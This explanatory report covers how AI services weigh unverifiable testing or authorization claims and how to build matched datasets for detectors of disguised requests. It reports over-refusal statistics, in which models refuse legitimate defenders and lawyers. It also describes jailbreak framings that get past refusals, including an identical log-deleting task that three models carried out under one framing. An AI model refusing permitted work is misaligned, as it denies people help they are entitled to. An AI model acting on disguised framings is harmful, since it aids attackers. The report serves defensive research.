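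An honest-sounding purpose sometimes changes the answer. OpenAI says its model should refuse to give tips for getting away with theft, but if a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list them without detailed instructions. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use the list and calls this result less than ideal. It treats lying about one's purpose as misuse by the user, which may lead to action against their account, and accepts that the model will sometimes be fooled.

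OpenAI is stricter about political persuasion. If a man describes himself in detail and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, the model may give him information and general arguments but should not tailor the persuasion to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI is considering everyone who might send such a request, much as Anthropic does when it recommends imagining 1,000 people sending the same message.

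In explaining how to treat unverified claims, Anthropic reasons mainly about the whole group of possible senders, while OpenAI relies more on fixed categories and gives the sender the benefit of the doubt within them. OpenAI's categories make its decisions easier to predict, but Anthropic's approach handles unanticipated requests better. Both companies let a false claim succeed when the possible harm is small.

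These documents describe intended behavior, and neither covers every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access Claude models and acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The OpenAI rules described here date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that mainly concerned other matters, along with small changes the company did not describe.

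Models can also depart from their written rules. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies by having one model write test prompts for each rule and another judge the answers. Anthropic's models followed the rules most closely. In the main comparison, however, each provider's own model judged the answers, so a high score may partly reflect a blind spot that both models share.

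### Weighing benefit against harm

When a request needs a suitable purpose and the service cannot check it, the formula from the first section can guide the decision. Answering is better than refusing if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*.

Suppose 1 percent of senders are harmful (*q* = 0.01) and the benefit to an honest sender, *B*, is 1. *H* is the harm from a harmful sender, in the same units. The left side is then 0.99. If *H* is 50, the right side is 0.5 and the service should answer. If *H* is 500, the right side is 5 and it should refuse. The two sides are equal when *H* is 99.

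Rearranging the formula shows that the largest share of harmful senders the service can accept is *B* / (*B* + *H*). This is about 2 percent when *H* is 50 and 0.2 percent when *H* is 500. A testing claim should change the decision only if it moves *q* across that limit. To lower *q* from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the claim would have to be about five times as common among honest senders as among harmful ones, which is a lot to expect when anyone can type it.

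*H* is the hardest of the formula's inputs to estimate. If 999 of every 1,000 harmful senders cause harm of 50 and the remaining one causes harm of 450,000, the average is about 500, so the service should refuse. But a service that had seen only a few dozen cases would probably have seen none of the worst kind, so it would estimate *H* at 50 and answer.

Besides leaving out the imitators that a successful claim attracts, the formula covers only one request at a time. A sender such as GTG-30006 can spread a harmful project over many requests that each pass. The formula also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. The honest sender gains from a permissive rule, but the person who gets the phishing message never agreed to bear the risk, so a service may reasonably give that person's losses extra weight.

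### Choosing the answer

The same arithmetic can compare full help and refusal with the answers in between. For the request with *H* at 500, full help is worth 0.99 − 5 = −4.01 and refusal is worth 0. If a script tied to a local test copy keeps 80 percent of the benefit and reduces the harm to 10, it is worth 0.79 − 0.10 = 0.69, more than either. It would be the best choice even with *H* at 50, where full help is worth 0.49.

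Full help is right when anyone is allowed to have the material, or when the service has confirmed the fact that permission depends on. Confirming a different fact is not enough. For example, an employee's badge shows where he works, but not whether the server's owner has agreed to a test.

A stand-in works well for testing whether something functions, but not for measuring quality, as when testing a moderation filter. It also fails when the sender can easily turn the harmless version into the harmful one. For example, if a script is limited only by the local address written in it, the limit is weak because changing the address takes seconds. To find a suitable stand-in, the service has to consider what the sender is trying to achieve. In OpenAI's example, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature and offer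 to help with the claim.

A partial answer stops at a safe level of detail. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training based on this idea, in which the model gives as much help as the safety rules permit instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants the model to give neutral facts without the step-by-step instructions or calculations that would increase the danger. For example, a model may describe the chemical components of methamphetamine in general terms but must leave out quantities and temperatures.

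Partial answers are of little use to professionals who need the missing detail, and a patient sender may be able to piece that detail together from several replies. Partial answers can also mislead: a tester who is given a deliberately weakened exploit and sees it fail may conclude that the server is safe. The service should therefore say when it has left something out.

A dishonest sender can answer a clarifying question as easily as an honest sender can, and can learn from it which facts matter. The attacker in Google's capture-the-flag case came up with a better story after only a refusal. If the model had asked about authorization, he would have learned which story to try. OpenAI forbids its models to ask about intent as a way to decide whether to refuse.

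Questions about the task are more useful. If a sender wants a load test, the service can ask for the server's address and the intended rate of traffic, then write a script that accepts only those values. The sender can still lie about owning the server, but has to name a particular target, which the service may be able to check. An honest sender gets a script that suits the job.

Some services pass risky requests to a less capable model. According to CNA, Anthropic's Fable 5 sends cybersecurity questions to an older model. The difference in ability can be large. Hacktron found that Claude Opus 5 produced an exploit that Opus 4.8 had struggled with. But an older model can still write a good phishing message, so the measure does little against simple fraud. The older model may also be too weak to help defenders with hard problems, and it may refuse them too if it has the same safeguards.

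A model still has to refuse when every useful answer is too dangerous to give an unverified sender. Honest senders then need a way to have their requests reviewed, such as a verified-access program that checks who they are. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told reporters after the Hugging Face incident that AI companies should control who gets which capabilities rather than apply the same refusals to everyone. Review works well for companies that plan their tests weeks ahead, but less well for students and hobbyists, who may have no organization to vouch for them.

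Review can also come too late. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program, five days after Hugging Face published its account of the attack and the refusals. Defenders who expect to handle real attack material should apply before they need access. When a service refuses a request, it can tell the sender where to apply without revealing what claim would have changed the answer.

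## Building matched examples for training and testing

A detector learns to tell honest requests from disguised ones using labelled examples. The quickest way to collect these is to download jailbreaks as the harmful examples and ordinary chatbot questions as the harmless ones. A detector trained on this data will score well on similar data, but it will also flag a woman testing her own sign-up page, because none of the harmless training examples mention a test.

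### Four kinds of request

To prevent this, the builder separately varies whether the core request is harmless or prohibited and whether the sender claims it is for testing. For the sign-up script, this gives four combinations. A staging site is a private copy of a website where developers try out changes.

| | No testing claim | Testing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless core request | A script that registers 300 accounts on the sender's own staging site | The same script for the same site, with a remark that it is for a load test |
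| Prohibited core request | A script that registers 300 accounts on another company's service, without its permission | The same script for the same service, with the same remark |

Only the bottom-right cell contains disguised requests. Each row is a matched pair in which only the claim changes, while within each column only the target and the sender's right to use it change. The claim should have the same wording in both rows, since a liar can copy an honest tester's wording.

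Suppose each cell has 1,000 examples. A detector that flags every testing claim catches all the disguised requests, but it also flags 1,000 of the 2,000 harmless ones. If the builder leaves out the harmless requests with a testing claim, the same detector gets a perfect score, because every remaining claim belongs to a disguised request. A detector trained on this set learns to treat the claim itself as the sign of harm, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal the mistake.

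The set also needs disguised requests. Without them, every testing claim in it is honest, and the detector learns to accept such claims. It needs plain prohibited requests so that the builder can check whether adding a testing claim makes the detector more likely to allow the same script. Plain harmless requests are the easiest to find, and most collections have plenty.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured the effect of leaving harmless requests out of safety training data. Its training set, WildJailbreak, combines harmful and harmless requests with plain and jailbreak-style wording. The team trained versions of a small Llama 2 model on different parts of this set, along with general instructions. The version trained on all four combinations refused 1.6 percent of harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the version trained only on the harmful combinations refused 54.4 percent. Leaving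 out the harmless requests lowered the failure rate on harmful jailbreaks only from 1.7 to 0.2 percent. Refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed (8.8 percent against 10.0), so a builder who tested only those would have missed the problem. These models refuse requests instead of scoring them, but the same lopsided data would push a separate classifier toward the same error.

Varying two factors separately can also show that a detector relies on the wrong one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well language models recognize that a prompt comes from an evaluation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. One Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on a set of 5,733 prompts that varied format and context separately. Much of its apparent skill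 had come from the format of benchmark prompts.

Disguised and honest requests should match in length, tone and detail as closely as they do in the claim they make. If the disguised requests come from jailbreak forums and the honest ones from office software, the detector can separate them by length alone. If only the honest requests name a server and a traffic rate, the detector learns to accept any request that includes those details.

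### Sources of examples

Real traffic shows how people write their requests, but it seldom shows who is lying. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and then kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in the roughly 16,850 remaining prompts, and the team grouped these uses into about 5,700 clusters. This method works well for learning how people disguise requests, but it is a poor way to collect honest test requests because it excludes any request the moderation tool didn't flag.

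Real requests also contain passwords, customer names and internal addresses, and a provider may have promised not to reuse them. Removing private details can invalidate a request's label. If a cleaning program replaces every web address with example.com, readers can't tell the sender's staging site from another company's service. The program should give each site its own reserved domain name and record separately who owns it.

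The organizers of a sanctioned exercise know who has permission, so nobody has to guess at the senders' intentions. Every request in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied was legitimate. The researchers found authorization claims by searching for terms such as "blue team", "authorized" and "training". They acknowledge that keyword labels can be wrong, and "training" could easily appear in a request that claims no permission. When they rewrote prompts to remove the claim but keep the task, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This comparison fills the top row of the table, but the competition has no examples for the bottom row. A detector trained only on the competition's requests would learn that every authorization claim is true.

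Experts can write the missing requests and change one fact at a time, and they know what a real tester would ask for. But they are slow, and they tend to write like experts, whereas a student testing their first website may not know the term "load test".

Models can generate variants with little effort, but some of the results are bad. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a jailbreak defense, asked a model for "legal and unharmful" prompts that combine a role with a task, which is a quick way to produce harmless examples with special framings. But in the sample prompt it gave the model to imitate, a college admissions officer whose family is threatened with severe consequences asks how to identify applicants' race, and many reviewers would hesitate to call that harmless.

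A sensible approach is to take tactics from real traffic and honest wording from exercises, have experts write the seed pairs, and use a model only to vary the phrasing. Someone other than the writer should then check the pairs, since a small change in wording can turn a harmless request into a prohibited one.

### Four public sets and what they lack

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made with the smallest edits possible, such as changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. The type closest to a special scenario places an alarming act in a safe setting, such as a video game or a boxing match. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 24 of those 25 questions. The researchers attribute such errors to lexical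 overfitting, in which the model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of the sentence around it.

Violence in a game is harmless, but a script requested as a test is still a real script aimed at a real server. XSTest therefore shows whether a detector takes context into account, but not whether it misses harmful requests when the context is false. Its prompts are also single English sentences, far shorter than a typical request for test code.

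Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write and check the prompts in *OR-Bench*. A lightly restricted model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five that sounded risky but were meant to be safe. Three other models voted on the rewrites, and 80,000 passed. The set also has about 1,000 hard prompts (safe ones that several leading models refused) and 600 harmful ones.

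In a comparison with expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16 percent of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8 percent of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 mislabelled prompts in the full set, although they say fewer than a tenth were harmful to begin with.

OR-Bench has few testing claims by design. The model that rewrote its prompts had instructions to avoid fictional or theoretical settings and words such as "legal" and "safe", because early attempts had relied on them too heavily. A few testing claims remain, including one request to bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration or inspection. Although a smuggler could send the same request, the dataset labels it safe.

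WildJailbreak comes closest to the four-cell design. It has 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 harmful jailbreak-style ones and 78,706 harmless jailbreak-style ones. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests. Models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen jailbreak tactics, and filters removed results that were off topic or no longer harmful. A similar process turned plain harmless requests into harmless jailbreak-style ones.

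Because its prompts combine several tactics, the set cannot isolate the effect of a testing claim. Its harmless half also looks more like jailbreakers' work than testers' work. One example wraps a question about prejudice against left-handed people in a code language and tells the model to ignore earlier protocols. Someone running a load test has no reason to write like that, so a detector could handle all 78,706 of these harmless prompts correctly and still misjudge an ordinary request from a quality-assurance engineer.

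Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote the 110 malicious agent tasks in *AgentHarm* by hand, after finding that language models produced unrealistic ones. There are ten tasks in each of eleven categories, and a separate person reviewed every task. Each task has four versions, detailed or open-ended and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for 440 in total. The agent uses imitation tools that affect nothing outside the test.

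Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a fake passport and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The researchers wanted to measure how well an agent works when it cooperates, so they wrote the harmless tasks to be ones that models would rarely refuse. Models do rarely refuse them, which makes them nearly useless for measuring over-refusal. The harmful tasks are openly malicious, so they contain no false claim for a detector to identify. To adapt the set, a builder would need to add the same testing claim to the harmful and harmless tasks, and rewrite the harmless ones until they differ from the harmful ones only in the target or the permission.

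The original results for all four sets come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Cui and colleagues already considered XSTest too easy for Llama 3, a 2024 model that answered nearly all of the set's safe questions properly.

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that test whether a detector reacts to suspicious words rather than actual harm. *InjecGuard* (2024) created it by comparing word frequencies in prompt-injection attacks and ordinary requests, picking out words much more common in the attacks, and having a model write 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on these prompts. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8 percent with one suspicious word to 10.6 percent with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5 percent. Two other models flagged nothing, which is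 only a good result if they also catch attacks. A builder could apply the same method to words such as "authorized", "sandbox" and "staging".

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) used a design better suited to requests that claim to be tests. It placed a harmful request and a harmless counterpart at the same point inside four framings, one of which was a red-team exercise. No independent reviewer had checked the counterparts, and the researchers later found one that was still harmful and another that was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the main results by less than one percentage point, but two bad pairs could change the results substantially in a small test set.

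### What annotators should record

A single label of "harmful" or "harmless" mixes several judgments. The annotator should record the core request, the framing and the final decision separately, along with the facts that he or she may assume. For three requests with the same load-test claim, the records might look like this:

| Label | Own staging site | Another company's service | Address with no known owner |
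|---|---|---|---|
| Core request | Bulk registration, allowed with the owner's permission | The same | The same |
| Framing | Load test | Load test | Load test |
| Facts to assume | The sender controls the site | The company has not agreed | Nothing about ownership or permission |
| Decision | Allow | Flag | The text cannot settle it |

Without the row of facts, one annotator may assume an unknown sender is honest and another may assume the opposite, so they will disagree even though both read the request correctly. Separate labels also let the service recompute decisions after a policy change, such as allowing bulk registration for everyone, without rereading every request. The core-request label should record which of the three classes from the previous section applies, because a testing claim cannot change the decision in two of them.

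Annotators should see the same information that the detector will receive. If they read an investigator's report and the detector receives only the message, the labels will depend on information the detector cannot have. The dataset builder may keep the true story in a separate field, which is useful for evaluating a system that can look up who owns a domain.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) shows how precise a core-request label can be. It sorts 1,554 prompts, all from earlier academic datasets, by whether the sender wants working malicious code or only knowledge about security. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which comes with a similar prompt bank, publishes every judge's vote as well as the consensus, so other researchers can exclude the prompts the judges disagreed on or study only those.

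At least two people should label each request independently, and the builder should measure how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators each mark 90 percent of requests as harmless and agree on 90 percent of all requests, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, because two people marking at random in those proportions would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Röttger and colleagues reached values between 0.89 and 0.97, but their annotators were judging whether a model had refused, which is much easier to see than whether a stranger has permission. The builder should compute kappa separately for each label. High agreement on the core request with low agreement on the decision usually means the instructions left out a fact.

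Some requests will remain undecidable, and the set should label them as such. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of cybersecurity assistance, has 50 benign, 50 high-risk and 50 ambiguous requests. In the ambiguous requests, the requested capability has both good and bad uses, or the authorization, target or setting is incomplete. Three cybersecurity experts selected the requests from 300 candidates and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels but discards the cases that experts disagree about, which a working detector will still receive. Those cases could go in a separate file.

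Forcing ambiguous requests into two classes makes a detector's scores for them arbitrary. If the same text appears 70 times as honest and 30 times as disguised, the best score a detector can learn for it is 0.3, which reflects only how many copies of each the builder included. It is better to label the text as unsettled and train the service to give a limited answer or check ownership.

### Splits and leakage

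The builder has to keep part of the set for testing and should not choose it at random. If a model wrote twenty versions of one load-test request, a random split will put some in the training part and others in the test part, and the detector will get credit for recognizing near copies. Hawkins and colleagues' "sudo mode" result has this weakness.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests safeguards for groups of AI agents, avoids this by assigning all versions of a framing to either development or evaluation. Its team used six framings for development and twelve others for evaluation, each with six versions. They fixed all the versions before testing and dropped none because of their scores. For the harmless messages, they used 24 request templates for calibration and 24 different ones for testing.

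In a crossed set, the builder can hold out core requests as well as framings. For example, 100 core requests, each written in the same ten framings, make 1,000 framed requests. Holding out 20 core requests and two framings leaves 640 examples for training and 40 in which both parts are new. The other 320 combine a new part with a familiar one and help to explain failures. If the detector does well on new core requests with familiar framings but badly on familiar core requests with new framings, it has memorized the framings. The plain version of a core request should be held out if that core request is held out, and used for training otherwise.

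A classifier can also use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut to its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Another identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of them was enough to label its prompts. The performance gap also appeared in datasets that mixed both kinds, and Fomin could not close it with standard corrections such as reweighting the examples.

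Filling the four cells from four different collections recreates this shortcut, so the same people or models should write all four versions of a request, following the same instructions.

Splitting by date gives a more realistic test, because a deployed detector always receives requests written after its training. The builder trains on examples from before a cut-off date and tests on later ones, after removing later copies of old prompts. The builder dates model-written examples by when their tactic first appeared, since a prompt generated yesterday may imitate a trick from 2023.

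Public test sets can enter training without anyone intending to cheat. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes detectors trained on 26 public sets, any of which would be a poor test of the finished detectors. The training data also includes new harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. The training and test portions of these prompts both take those words from NotInject, so a good score does not show that a detector can handle other words. Even a builder who selects training data carefully may start from a guard model whose developers used the test set. Combining sets also adds duplicates, so Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, removed overlapping prompts from five benchmarks before pairing the rest with harmless counterparts.

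Andriushchenko and colleagues put a canary string in AgentHarm's public files, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training, though it only works if developers look for it. They also kept 30 percent of the tasks private and ran those on their own deployments of the models, because a prompt sent to a company's public service may end up in that company's logs. Another 10 percent are for adjusting settings, so that the public test tasks can be saved for a single final run. A builder who keeps tuning a detector after seeing its test score needs a new test set, even if nobody else has seen the old one.

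## Which features of a request carry information

A feature of a request is informative if it appears more often in disguised requests than in genuine ones, or less often. A detector's builder can measure the difference on labelled examples, but the people who wrote those examples weren't trying to beat the finished detector. People who learn that a phrase counts against them will drop it, but they can't as easily drop the parts that make the output useful to them, such as the target or the demand for working code, so those parts stay informative for longer.

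In the formula from the first section, some features change the estimate of *H*, the harm that one misuse would do, and others change *q*, the share of senders who would misuse the answer.

### Eight candidate features

| Feature | What it can show | What it cannot show | How a liar can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational detail | How much work remains before someone could misuse the output | Whether the sender has permission, since hired testers need detail too | Asking for less, and getting less |
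| Target | That a reserved or local address keeps the output away from other people's systems | Who owns an unfamiliar address, or whether the owner has agreed | Changing the address after receiving the script |
| Scope and dates | Facts that someone could check | Whether those facts are true | Inventing them, at some risk if the service checks |
| Whether a stand-in would do | Whether the stated purpose needs the harmful version | Anything about work that has no stand-in, such as malware analysis | Claiming a purpose that has no stand-in |
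| Fit between output and claimed test | That a purpose is false or incomplete, if the two don't match | That a purpose is true, if they do match | Choosing a claim that suits the output |
| Scale and concealment | That the output would help someone avoid the target's defenses | Bad intent, when the test is of those defenses | Giving up concealment, and probably getting caught |
| Attempts to switch rules off | That the sender expects a refusal | Whether the core request is harmful | Leaving them out |
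| Bare claim of role or permission | What kind of answer would suit an honest sender | Whether the claim is true | Typing whatever works |

Operational detail mainly affects *H*. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-level scale to measure this detail in proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a software flaw is real. A level-one demonstration only triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program. Level two gives an attacker limited control, and level three provides a reusable means of attack. Level four achieves the unauthorized result or would after trivial changes.

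To test the scale, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write full exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. A level-four proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At level three, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. The team therefore treats levels three and four as risky. Pairs of security experts gave a proof of concept the same level 52.5 percent of the time, but they agreed on whether it was risky 82.4 percent of the time. A builder who needs reliable labels may do better with two classes than with four.

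Current models do not distinguish risky requests from safe ones well. Five of the seven closed models in the benchmark refused every risky request but also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade a request by how much of an attack the model would carry out. They illustrate the grades with requests about one private codebase. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and listing its common vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the model writes exploits for those vulnerabilities, it does the main technical work of an attack. If it also finds live targets and runs the exploits against them, it completes nearly all of the attack. The experts who assigned the grades ignored the sender's stated purpose. The framework does not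 yet distinguish writing an attack script from running it. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, since an organization may want to allow writing scripts but prohibit running them.

In the sign-up example, whether the request is harmful depends on its target. Reserved names, such as those ending in .test, are easy to judge. A well-known company's domain is harder to judge than it looks, because agencies test their clients' websites and developers test connections to outside payment services. A bare network address may belong to the sender, to a stranger or to a cloud provider that rents it to a different customer each week.

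Scope and dates are useful even before anyone checks them, because they can conflict with the rest of the request. A sender may describe a test that ended last month, or ask for help with a server that the stated scope excludes. Honest people make these mistakes too, so a conflict is a reason to ask about the task. A consistent scope proves little, because senders can write their own scope files, as GTG-50020 did.

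A request can be compared with what the claimed test requires, to see whether any part of it doesn't fit the test and whether a harmless stand-in would work as well. One example in Linder and colleagues' framework is a request, presented as part of a security assessment, for a script that evades a computer's protective software and copies every document on the machine. Evading the software fits a test of detection, but copying every document doesn't, because a few dummy files would show equally well whether the software raises an alarm. The service could write the script for dummy files, and if the sender then insisted on the real documents, that would be some reason for doubt.

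Large scale is weak evidence of harmful intent, because a load test needs heavy traffic. Concealment is stronger evidence, because a tester who controls the site rarely needs to rotate IP addresses or vary browser details, just as she rarely needs to solve CAPTCHAs. Deleting logs has even fewer legitimate uses. Linder and colleagues describe a request to search cloud storage for files that probably contain passwords, download them and clear the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it was introduced one way and carried it out when it was introduced another, although the actions were identical.

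The same framework includes how often legitimate users would make a request. Making a program start at login on a Windows computer is common, while the equivalent on a Cisco Meraki network device is unusual. Linder and colleagues call rarity a weak signal, because plenty of honest administrative work happens only once a year. Their experts also estimated rarity from their own work experience, so a provider would get a better estimate by counting requests in its traffic.

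Attempts to switch off a model's rules are clearly recognisable from their wording. Hawkins and colleagues extracted keywords from their jailbreak collection and from ordinary prompts. Both mentioned ChatGPT, but the jailbreaks were more likely to mention OpenAI and to use words such as "ethical", "guidelines" and "morality". The researchers suggest measuring how much a prompt discusses the model's developer and its policies. This would work on prompts that claim a developer mode but would miss a false load test, which need not mention OpenAI. It could also flag an engineer whose job is to check whether a chatbot follows its guidelines. The researchers' count of labelled jailbreaks by type lists no "research experiment" prompts, the type closest to a testing claim.

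### The student cyber-defense study

Bare claims of permission are the feature with the most direct evidence. Much of it comes from Campbell and colleagues' study of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The study covered 2,390 single-message requests for help and the responses of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6 percent for Llama to 19.5 percent for Claude. They refused 43.8 percent of requests to secure a system's configuration and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware, but none about analyzing logs.

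Requests with an offensive term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for the rest. The refusal rate was 21.8 percent for requests with an authorization claim and 11.6 percent for those without one. Requests with both an offensive term and an authorization claim were refused 50.0 percent of the time.

The 50.0 percent refusal rate is based on only about 10 requests, roughly five of which were refused. The published percentages imply that about 118 requests contained an offensive term and that only about 10 of those also contained an authorization claim.

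The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and compared them by AUC, the same measure as AUROC in the previous section. Here it is the chance that a refused request scores above an answered one. A classifier that used only text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers) reached 0.827. One that used only the offensive terms and authorization claims reached 0.572, little better than guessing.

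Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful material rather than to particular words. The rarity of the keywords offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Of the 291 refusals, about 255 involved requests with no offensive term, and a list of 11 words can't rank requests that contain none of them. The embedding result still shows that something in the full text predicts refusal much better than the keywords do, but it doesn't identify what that is.

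Several weaknesses in the measurements limit what the study shows about authorization claims. For example, the loose keyword labels count "our network", "competition" and "defender" as authorization claims, but "Defender" is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus product.

The automatic refusal counter also overcounts refusals. It marks a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a malware sample could easily contain either. In a check of 200 responses, the counter marked 50 percent as refusals, while human reviewers marked 35 percent. The researchers regard their rates as upper bounds and expect the patterns to hold. But if the counter makes more mistakes on answers about exploits and malware, it also exaggerates the difference between requests with and without offensive terms.

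The most direct evidence is the rewording experiment, in which the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. These percentages imply that about ten requests had a different outcome after rewording. According to the appendix, the researchers reworded requests that the model had already refused. Because a model's responses vary, it can answer a request it refused earlier, so retrying only the refused requests can lower the refusal rate but can't raise it. The appendix reports no control in which the researchers sent the refused requests again unchanged, so some of the fall may come from retrying.

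The rewording also changed more than the claim. In the published example, a student wanted a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out. The reworded request still gave a cybersecurity challenge as the purpose, but dropped the remark about training a team and replaced slang with standard terms. Llama refused the original request and answered the reworded one.

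The results cover only how three models from 2024 treated honest people, which is a larger problem for anyone building a detector. They don't measure how often dishonest people make the same claims, and a builder needs to know that to decide how much weight to give a claim.

### Authority claims in legal work

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found a similar reaction with a better design. They took 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench on violence, sex, crime and related subjects, and sent each one to four small models with and without an introductory sentence. One introduction said that the sender was a defense lawyer and another that he or she was legal counsel to a national supreme court. A third was a jailbreak which told the model that its usual restrictions did not apply. The models ran at a setting that removes random variation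 between answers, so retrying explains little of the difference. The refusal rates for the English prompts, in percent, were:

| Model | No introduction | Defense lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Both legal roles clearly raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus, while Qwen refused very little under any introduction. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement of profession than after an open attempt to switch off their rules. The reported increase from the legal roles is a factor of 2 to 20. In the pooled English results for the three affected models, the factor is between about 1.4 and 2.6, and the largest increases occurred in other languages. With the supreme court introduction,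 Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4 to 25.1 percent in French, but only from 1.9 to 3.5 percent in German.

The team's other test counts against one possible explanation, that the role seemed out of place because a supreme court has no obvious reason to send many of these prompts. In that test, the models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, a task that suits a court's legal counsel. Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8 to 69.0 percent when the sender claimed that role. Apertus also refused more, but Gemma and Qwen refused less than 1 percent with or without the claim.

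Kucherenko and colleagues paraphrased the two legal introductions in only one category, and the effect remained. They did not test an irrelevant introduction of similar length, such as a claim to be a gardener, so part of the effect could come from adding any formal preamble. The results apply to small models that an office can run on its own machines. Automated monitors can make the opposite error and approve more when a message claims authorization, so a builder cannot assume that every model distrusts such claims.

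### Changing one feature at a time

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) uses a benchmark of 270 research scenarios, each written as four requests for help with misconduct, from blatant to well hidden, and one legitimate request. Two human reviewers and two language models labelled nine features of the misconduct requests, such as whether the sender gives a motive or names a victim. All four agreed closely on whether a request was an instruction or a question. The models agreed much less on whether the output itself would contain the improper content, with a kappa of 0.45, while the humans reached 0.83.

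The researchers then had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 200 requests, changing only one feature in each. Claude refused to rewrite 40, and 116 of the others passed the team's checks. Eight models answered the original and rewritten versions.

| Change to the request | Requests | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an instruction to a question about whether the action is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% |
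| Stating the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| Stating the sender's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| From a goal of misleading others to one of improving the document | 13 | 44.2% | 41% |

The last change is the most relevant to disguised testing, because it replaces a bad purpose with a respectable one. It reduced refusals by about 3 percentage points, but with only 13 requests the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the result is compatible with no effect. In the wider set of requests, those that gave document quality as the goal had a refusal rate 7 points lower than comparable requests with a misleading goal. That supports the idea that a respectable goal makes a model less likely to refuse, but the requests may have differed in other ways.

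The largest change in the table is the least useful for detection because it changes the core request to a harmless one. The sender asks whether it is acceptable to hide data, and a model responds correctly by explaining why that would be wrong. Stating the hidden facts or the motive makes the misconduct easier to see, but a deceptive sender will leave both out.

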